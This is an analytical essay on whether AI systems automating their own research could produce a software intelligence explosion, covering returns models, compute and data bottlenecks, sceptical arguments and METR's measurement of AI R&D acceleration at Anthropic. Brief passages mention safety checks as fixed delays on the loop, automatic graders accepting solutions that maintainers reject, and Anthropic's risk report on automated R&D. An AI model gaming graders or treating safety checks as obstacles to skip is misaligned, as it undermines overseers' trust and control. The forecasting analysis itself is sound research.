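The returns parameter r is the number of times S doubles when R doubles. At r = 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as good. The second equation assumes that AI systems do all the research, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research each month. The constant k depends on how many chips there are.

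To double S, the total effort R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 2 that factor is 1.41, which means that each doubling of S takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. But the AI systems now work twice as fast, so the doubling takes 1.41/2, or about 71%, of the time. In general, every doubling of S multiplies its growth rate by

2 / 2^(1/r) = 2^(1 − 1/r).

This is above 1 when r is above 1, and below 1 when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, later doublings go as follows.

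| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first four doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |

Research gets harder in all three rows. The loop speeds up as long as the difficulty less than doubles each time the software doubles.

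The constant k affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates. Suppose company A has r = 0.7 and a first doubling of three months, while company B has r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months. A stays ahead for nearly three years, even though its progress keeps slowing while B's speeds up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number" for improvements, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and a loop can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

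### Why the model's infinity is not a forecast

At r = 2 the doubling times form a series, 12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + …, which adds up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Taken literally, this means the software would double infinitely many times within that period.

The twentieth doubling would take about half a day, during which the AI systems would have to think of improvements, test them and put them into a working successor. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time one trip round the loop takes the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first eight doublings still take 38 months and make the software 256 times as good. After that, the software gets twice as good every month, which is extremely fast but is ordinary exponential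 growth.

There is presumably also a limit to how much work a chip can do, however good its software. The 41 months are best read as an upper limit on how long the model can apply. The model could still describe the first several doublings well, and those may be enough for a fast takeoff.

### What each kind of failure does to the loop

The next table starts from r = 2 and adds one problem at a time.

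| Problem | Months for the first four doublings | Total time in the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 41 months |
| Every doubling takes 50% longer | 18, 12.7, 9, 6.4 | 61 months |
| One stall of 12 months, during the third doubling | 12, 8.5, 18, 4.2 | 53 months |
| Every doubling takes two extra months | 14, 10.5, 8, 6.2 | No end; approaches one doubling every two months |
| Each doubling wastes 20% of the research effort still useful | 12, 10.6, 9.4, 8.3 | 103 months |
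| Each doubling wastes 40% of it | 12, 14.1, 16.7, 19.6 | No end; keeps slowing down |

A loss that grows with capability has the same effect as a lower r. The 20% loss reduces an r of 2 to about 1.2, and the 40% loss reduces it to about 0.8. The loop stops accelerating when the loss reaches 29%.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on the case in the second row. It argues that running out of human-made training data makes each stage harder by about the same proportion, so every step might take 50% longer but progress would still accelerate. The arithmetic is right if the slowdown is proportional, but an obstacle that adds a fixed number of months to each step is more serious. Adding two months makes little difference to a doubling that takes 12 months, but a large one to the tenth doubling, which would otherwise take only 16 days. A safety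 check or a full-scale training run is a fixed delay of this kind unless it gets faster along with everything else.

The failures in earlier sections fall in different rows. Out-of-date updates in self-play are a proportional handicap. If a third of the loop's rounds undid earlier ones, the loop would take about 123 months instead of 41, but it would still accelerate. Replaying old data to prevent forgetting is a much smaller handicap of the same kind, as long as the share of old data doesn't have to grow.

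In a closed cycle, the software would keep returning to where it had been while effort accumulated, so S would have no upward trend. That would be far worse than loops of wins around a rising trend, which waste only some of the effort, and probably less of it as the players improve. No one has yet found a closed cycle in a language-model experiment.

Plateaus are harder to classify. A plateau is a single stall if a developer gets past it by finding a new source of questions, but when plateaus keep returning and each takes longer to escape, they lower r. An example would be a questioner that keeps getting better at writing tasks no model can learn from.

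A change of direction affects the model's second equation, because a system may get much better at its own tests without getting equally better at AI research. At r = 2, the loop stops accelerating if each doubling of the software raises useful research by only 41%.

The loop can also speed up for a while and then fade even if nothing has gone wrong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a growth spurt in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It happens when AI can improve only part of the training process, like the routine in the earlier example that took up 40% of training time. However fast that routine becomes, the other 60% still takes as long as before. It also happens when a routine has little room to improve. One that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

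Cunningham and colleagues also consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI quickly gets better at mathematics, improving algorithms and other work that can be checked, but not at most other jobs. The research loop needs only those abilities, so it could keep accelerating while the wider economy changed much more slowly.

### Estimates of r

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is simply one growth rate divided by the other. Cunningham and colleagues assume that training efficiency has tripled each year, meaning that developers need a third as much computing power to reach the same capability. They also assume that staff and computing power for experiments have roughly tripled. That gives

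r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

exactly on the line between speeding up and slowing down. They list other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency too, and these give very different values of r. In this table, research effort triples every year in every row.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 0.83 |
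| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All of training | 2.10 |

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth at the leading companies range from doubling to tripling each year. If all research inputs had only doubled each year, r in the middle row would be about 1.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges extend both above and below 1, and they warn that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Forethought's original report concluded more confidently that the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It seems that r could be well above or well below 1.

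### Whether computing power holds research back

Even a good historical estimate of r might not apply to a software intelligence explosion. In the past, companies added researchers and chips together. In an explosion, AI labour grows enormously while the number of chips stays about the same.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. The elasticity has a very large effect on total research effort, which the table gives for the case where computing power stays fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

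| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate that with an elasticity above 1, an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. With an elasticity of exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to exceed 1. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. On those figures, labour's share was 41%, so r would have to be above 2.4 if the elasticity is exactly 1.

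If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require better software to make further proportional gains easier to find. An explosion could then happen even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One study tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

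Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption and supposed that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though chips have become cheaper. This change gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

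So the same data support opposite answers, and neither is very secure. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of their second equation, which leaves only the number of employees to explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, nine times as much as the final training runs. Using a different constant ratio would not change the estimated elasticities, but a discrepancy this large suggests that nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio has changed.

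Better researchers could plausibly get more from the same compute by choosing more promising experiments, designing them more carefully and learning more from small ones, but someone eventually has to test a new method at full scale. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy, although there is no good estimate for AI research. The elasticity may also change, and Whitfill suggests that an explosion could run for a while and then fade when the elasticity falls below 1.

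A separate problem arises if new methods work well only in large training runs. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, treats this as a central question in the debate. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. When T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising A above 100 adds nothing.

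Forethought's article on data is mostly optimistic about acceleration. Its most important concession is that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growing training runs, then r is half its estimated value, which could "very plausibly" block a software intelligence explosion. An r of 2 would fall to 1, and an r of 1.5 to 0.75. The estimates in the table above suggest that halving is plausible. On the logarithmic scale that r uses, the 1.5-fold yearly gain in small models is only 44% of the 2.5-fold gain in the largest.

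The best counterargument is that companies looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company with a fixed supply would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. Such a search could then find more than past progress suggests. Nobody has tried this with thousands of capable AI researchers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

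### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) makes the most specific sceptical claim, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that today's loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies but no sudden jump to superintelligence, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

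Naam bases this on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply a much smaller gap. The returns model assumes that doubling the software doubles research effort. That would be true if AI did all the research, but people still do part of it, so Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how much research effort rises as software improves.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop keeps going only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

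Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents had no clearly proven benefit. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, the loop would need to be about 1.8 times as strong, rather than five to ten times.

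However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. It also describes only people's work, which is one part of research. The next table shows how strong the loop would need to be, as a multiple of its present strength, for different gains in productivity. The last column assumes that labour accounts for 41% of research effort, as its share of spending at OpenAI suggests, and that the elasticity of substitution is 1.

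| Gain in productivity over the 16 points | If all research effort rises by this much | If only labour does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 17.8 |

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Naam's range is therefore a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it depends on cautious assumptions about productivity.

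The calculation is also very sensitive to r. With r = 2, the loop needs only half as much extra effort per point, so 9% would already be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year of fast-changing technology. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the latest nine points, the loop would be at the threshold now. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

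In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose". They find the evidence for bottlenecks less than overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This seems the strongest reply to Naam, because a measurement of a partly automated loop is weak evidence about a fully automated one. A tool that speeds up only half of the work in a project can at most double the project's speed, but that limit doesn't apply to a tool that does all of the work.

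In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's other arguments: AI can so far automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability should bring a smaller speedup, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more chips and money. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Rising cost alone can't settle whether the loop speeds up or fades, because each doubling takes 41% more work than the last even at r = 2.

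Chips and money could also become part of the loop, because better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not, though it would presumably be slower, since factories and power stations take time to build.

### Lambert's case that the loop leaks

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to prevent a fast takeoff. Lambert says an explosion would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be bigger than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency as it goes. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions and predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential".

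How sceptical it is to expect straight-line progress depends on the measure. For the software level S to rise in a straight line, r would have to be 0.5, and successive doublings would take 12, 24 and 48 months. But a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index means that S is doubling at a steady rate, which happens at r = 1.

One reason the feedback loop can slow is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. This fits the trouble agents have had training other models. Lambert also expects a "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one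 harder.

Forethought's argument about proportional handicaps answers much of this well. If every generation of models loses a third of its potential gains to friction, takeoff comes later but still accelerates. The complexity brake is just diminishing returns, which r already includes. Losses would prevent acceleration only if they grew quickly as AI improved.

Lambert does claim that the more computing power and agents are put on a problem, "the more loss and repetition shows up". Suppose that doubling the number of agents produces only 50% more useful research because they repeat each other's work. At r = 2, each doubling of the software would still take about 6% less time than the one before. If doubling the agents produced only 41% more useful research, the acceleration would stop.

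Historical estimates of r already reflect duplicated work among human researchers, so duplication by AI agents would lower r only if they duplicate more than humans do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests they might. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The experiment covers only one task and one generation of agents, but this kind of loss would lower r.

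In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics without showing that it could ask deep new questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics, where understanding is the main goal, because AI companies mostly want methods that work. Many advances come from persistence and from combining existing ideas. For example, researchers already knew about attention, the central mechanism of today's language models, before a 2017 paper built the transformer architecture around it. Patel argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

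This is a strong reply to the claim that AI needs human taste before it can speed up research, but a weaker one to the computing bottleneck. Checking a finished proof takes little computing power, while finding out whether a new training method works takes a training run. If small runs reliably predict large ones, AI research could soon follow mathematics. If they don't, AI systems could produce ideas far faster than any company could test them.

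## Whether a shortage of good data stops the loop or delays it

AI systems need data to learn from as well as chips to run on. If better AI cannot produce better data, the research loop could run short of training material however good its ideas are. Tom Davidson of Forethought separates three kinds of shortage:

| Shortage | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More of what the model already has | Extra programming tasks at the same level of difficulty |
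| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills already in the data | An expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
| Coverage | Skills that the data do not show at all | The steps of building a financial model, when the data contain only finished spreadsheets |

### What AI companies buy and what they make

AI companies pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI's "Project Mercury" reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training its AI. Mercor, which supplies this kind of labour, has a network of over 5 million experts, and its annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Most of its work so far has been for the leading AI developers. Davidson warns that suppliers' revenues overstate how much expert labour goes into leading models, because they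 include profit margins, ordinary crowd work and sales to other customers.

Companies also buy training environments, software where a model can practise a task and get a score. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* counts more than 35 companies selling them. A copy of a shopping or delivery website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Chinese developers buy from American suppliers too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate of about $500 million a year for the six largest, though this covers all kinds of training data.

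Spending more money does not always produce more good data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading developers, says that the scarce input is human expertise. Building environments that teach a model to resist malicious instructions hidden in text requires specialists in such attacks, and there are few to hire. McIntyre says that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

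The remaining source is data that models generate themselves. Some people guess that AI companies use around 20% of their computing power to generate it, which would mean billions of dollars at each company.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson went looking for data shortages that could stop a software intelligence explosion and came away doubtful. The argument has five steps:

1. Better software means reaching the same ability with less computing power and less data. Software progress therefore does not depend on an ever-growing quantity of data, and researchers can reuse the same data from one experiment to the next.
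2. Developers have so far raised data quality mostly by extracting what people already know or have built. The best data available this way form a "human-quality ceiling". Above it, AI has to construct better examples from scratch, which is harder.
3. New techniques arrive without the mass of human writing that taught models the old ones. Davidson calls the cost of making up for this a "paradigm tax".
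4. Both problems make each later stage harder by about the same proportion.
5. Progress therefore slows once and still accelerates.

The last two steps fit the returns model, in which a proportional handicap delays progress but does not stop it from accelerating. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion, but accepts that they could significantly delay its start, because AI must first match people at AI research.

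Step 2 seems right. People already write tasks they can check but could not solve, and a model's successful attempts at those are better than any human demonstration. A model can also think about a problem for a long time and then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Both methods use computing power, which is scarce in an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson adds that data in many areas are already close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

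### How much past progress came from better data

Step 1 counts better data as part of better software, and forecasts of the explosion extrapolate gains from data along with other software gains. These forecasts could mislead if much of the past gain came from a stock of human writing that is running out. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* called for tests that isolate the role of data, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, has since reported one.

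The researchers took a publicly known model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0. Making the same switch in model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap, so this split between data and design is rough. The yearly rate reported for both together compounds to about 15-fold over the six years, whereas independent gains would give 44-fold.

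Beren Millidge also argued from experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that better data mattered far more than most improvements in algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. Tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient, and the fairly modest differences in design between the two make a gain that large hard to explain. Epoch AI suspects that better data contributed, along with methods that work best in large training runs.

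The split may be quite different for the largest models. They have more capacity to absorb mediocre text, so careful filtering helps them less, and many design changes were valuable because they made huge training runs possible. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress.

If the split did hold, data would have supplied about two-thirds of past gains on the logarithmic scale that the returns parameter r uses. Davidson is right that losing the stock of human data slows progress only once if the stock just reduced the effort needed for each improvement by a constant factor. But if using up the stock was itself a source of gains, historical estimates of r wrongly count those gains as returns to research, and the true r is lower. An estimated r of 2 would fall to about 0.7 if data stopped improving, but would stay above 1 as long as work on data still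 yielded about a quarter of its former gains. Davidson already accepts a similar argument about computing power.

On the other hand, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, points out that many past improvements came from filtering text in different ways and testing the result, which automated researchers could do very quickly. And if data get gradually harder to improve as they approach the human ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed past progress. Davidson notes that r would then be higher past the ceiling, although he thinks a single slowdown is more likely.

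### What a successor to the transformer would lack

Suppose a model that knows transformers well invents a better architecture. It learned about transformers from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, but the only material on the new architecture is its own write-up, one codebase and some experiment logs. A person might be able to learn the new architecture from those. But language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, so the next model will learn very little from a few documents.

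The model would have to make the missing material itself. The quantities below are illustrative.

| What is missing | How the model could supply it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and example code | Write a million documents of 2,000 tokens, spending ten tokens for each one kept | $300,000 |
| Practice at building, tuning and repairing such models | Train on 10,000 tasks with automatic tests | $24 million |
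| Correct answers for those tasks | Run a 100-GPU-hour experiment for each, at $3 an hour | $3 million |
| Knowledge of how the architecture behaves at full size | Train a full-size model | One full training run |

The prices for tokens and practice come from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. In its example, a model attempts a task 64 times, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million, which costs $480. Using the task in five training runs raises the cost to $2,400. Mechanize sells such tasks and benefits if heavy spending looks sensible, so these figures may be high.

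The first three rows add up to about $27 million, less than 3% of the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed. The estimate leaves out the work of writing the tasks. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (Reed, 2026) describes a pace of one engineer-week per environment at Mechanize. At that pace, writing 10,000 tasks would take about 200 engineer-years, and none of the engineers would know the architecture at the start, so AI would have to do most of the work.

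Money therefore seems unlikely to stop the loop. A more serious problem is that a model that doesn't understand its own invention well will write poor explanations of it. Running the example code exposes code that fails, but not a wrong explanation of why the architecture works. The full-size run also adds a fixed delay for each new architecture.

### Whether the handicap stays the same

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. The first new architecture would probably still use familiar mathematics and programming languages, so much human writing would remain useful. A later one might build on ideas that no person has written about. The handicap would then grow from one stage to the next, but it would stop growing once no human writing was useful.

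Take the loop with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months. Suppose a doubling takes three times as long when no human writing helps, and that this slowdown shrinks in proportion to how much human writing helps.

| Doubling | Human writing still useful | Months without the handicap | Months with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 75% | 8.5 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 25% | 4.2 | 10.6 |
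| 5 | None | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | None | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| 7 | None | 1.5 | 4.5 |

For the first three years, an observer could reasonably conclude that this loop isn't accelerating. Then it speeds up almost as much as it would have without the handicap. The whole series takes 78 months instead of 41, just within Davidson's limit of a doubling. So Davidson's conclusion can hold even if the handicap is unequal at first.

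A handicap that kept growing quickly would stop the acceleration. This could happen, for example, if each new technique needed far more explanation than the last. At r = 2, acceleration could continue with the handicap growing by up to 41% with each doubling. At r = 1.2, the limit is 12%.

A reader's comment on Forethought's article suggests that an explosion might be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Good research judgement has to keep up with a moving field, which means learning from a few recent examples, and current AI does this badly. At first, Davidson expects people to keep handling the parts of research with little data. Without them, AI would have to rely on constant checking and very long thinking, which would slow progress but might not stop it.

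### Whether AI can master research without more data

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the need for data will slow the loop from the start. AI research includes designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Reed told Transformer that much of the data needed to learn these skills does not exist, because the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

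More efficient learning would not make up for missing data, since even a perfect learner learns nothing from an empty dataset. Reed argues that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Training on these is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Programming is the main exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself.

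Reed's example is the chipmaker TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera and narrated the job, AI developers would need months of recordings, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to work out how to use such unfamiliar data. Reed expects many such delays to stretch a takeoff by several years. But the example is a weak objection to a software intelligence explosion, which does not need AI to make chips.

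The objection is stronger for research judgement. Davidson answers that AI companies have complete access to the place where AI research happens, so they can study each failure and build data to correct it. But that access provides far more data on some decisions than on others. A company that runs 1,000 small experiments a day gets 365,000 results a year about which small changes help. If it also trains four full-size models a year, each combining 25 major design choices, it learns only how four combinations turned out and cannot easily tell which of the 100 choices were good. AI may therefore master the daily work of research long before it can judge major design choices, unless small experiments predict the results of large ones.

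### Whether a learning method transfers to other work

Davidson expects the explosion to produce a learning method that needs far less data, which AI could then use to learn other jobs. People often object that trained models cope badly with unfamiliar tasks. Davidson replies that learning methods transfer much better than trained models. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero method can train a network for either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound.

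AlphaZero is weaker evidence than it looks, because both games have exact rules, unlimited practice and a clear winner, which Reed says most work lacks. The transformer is a better example, but it may not be typical, since it is one of the most successful methods ever found and methods that failed to transfer are easily forgotten.

Reed doubts that AI systems in a data centre could even tell which learning method was better, because they would have to rely on their own tests. Software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. Davidson proposes developing a method on programming and mathematics, then trying it on something very different, such as an online game or specialised accounting software. Success there would be fairly good evidence if the developers kept some tasks back until the end. Otherwise, repeated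 testing would select methods that suit those tests.

If AI's research skills did not transfer to other work, AI would take longer to affect that work, but the research loop could still continue. Davidson calculates that recording 1,000 people doing the same job for four months would give AI about 300 years of experience. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. Firms may refuse to share such recordings, though they would have one less reason to refuse if it were agreed that the resulting AI would be used only inside the firm.

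Recordings also cover only what has already happened. Reed argues that some of the most useful data come from the choices of customers and competitors, and do not exist until somebody offers those people something new. A thousand recordings of a sales team would show how buyers responded to last year's product, but an AI that designed a different product would still have to put it on the market and wait for buyers to respond.

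## What the measured pace of AI progress says about takeoff speed

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, models should be improving faster now than they did before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far at whether this is happening inside a leading company. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025.

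### What METR measured

Anthropic invited the METR researchers in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for such work but accepts free use of the models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

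The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has risen since.

| METR's estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
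| Overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates how uncertain the result is because, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

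METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speedup, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times for all factors together. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

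Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have a noisy public measurement and the judgement of a team that saw much more but was not unanimous.

That judgement is close to Anthropic's. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed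 Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, takes this to mean that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration in that time. But METR is not confident in this finding, and the redactions cover its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. A year is also a short horizon for this question, because the compute shortage discussed earlier would become severe only once research labour had grown far beyond the supply of chips.

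### Cotra's calculation

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the productivity of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates in three steps how much more it takes. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see its redacted parts.

The first step separates software from chips. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total while training compute still contributes one unit, software would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If software contributed two-thirds of past progress instead of half, it would have to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2–3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

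The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is

√(labour × computing power for experiments),

with both measured against their old trends. If computing power stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, which gives 4–9 times.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times, with wide uncertainty.

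| Assumption | Result if it holds | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused the whole doubling | Software 2.5–3 times as fast | 2.2–2.6 times if AI caused 80% of it |
| Labour and experiments matter equally | Labour 4–9 times as effective | About 5–15 times if labour's weight is 41%, its share of OpenAI's research spending in the earlier example |
| Computing power for experiments stayed on trend | Labour 4–9 times | 2–4.5 times if it rose to double the trend |
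| The faster pace has lasted several months | Labour about 10 times | Much more if it has lasted longer |

The returns model can be used to check the last row. If research effort was already tripling every year, AI has to multiply total effort by 2 at first, by about 3.5 after six months and by 6 after a year to keep software moving at twice its old pace. Under Cotra's second assumption, it has to multiply labour by 4, 12 and 36 at the same points. The labour multiplier passes 10 after about five months, so Cotra's estimate fits an acceleration that AI has driven only since about the middle of 2026. If AI had driven it for the full year, researchers would now need to be about 36 times as effective, and nobody reports anything like that. This supports METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start.

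Cotra compares being ten times as effective to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from each researcher becoming a team of ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, close to Cotra's figure. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji in a chat channel.

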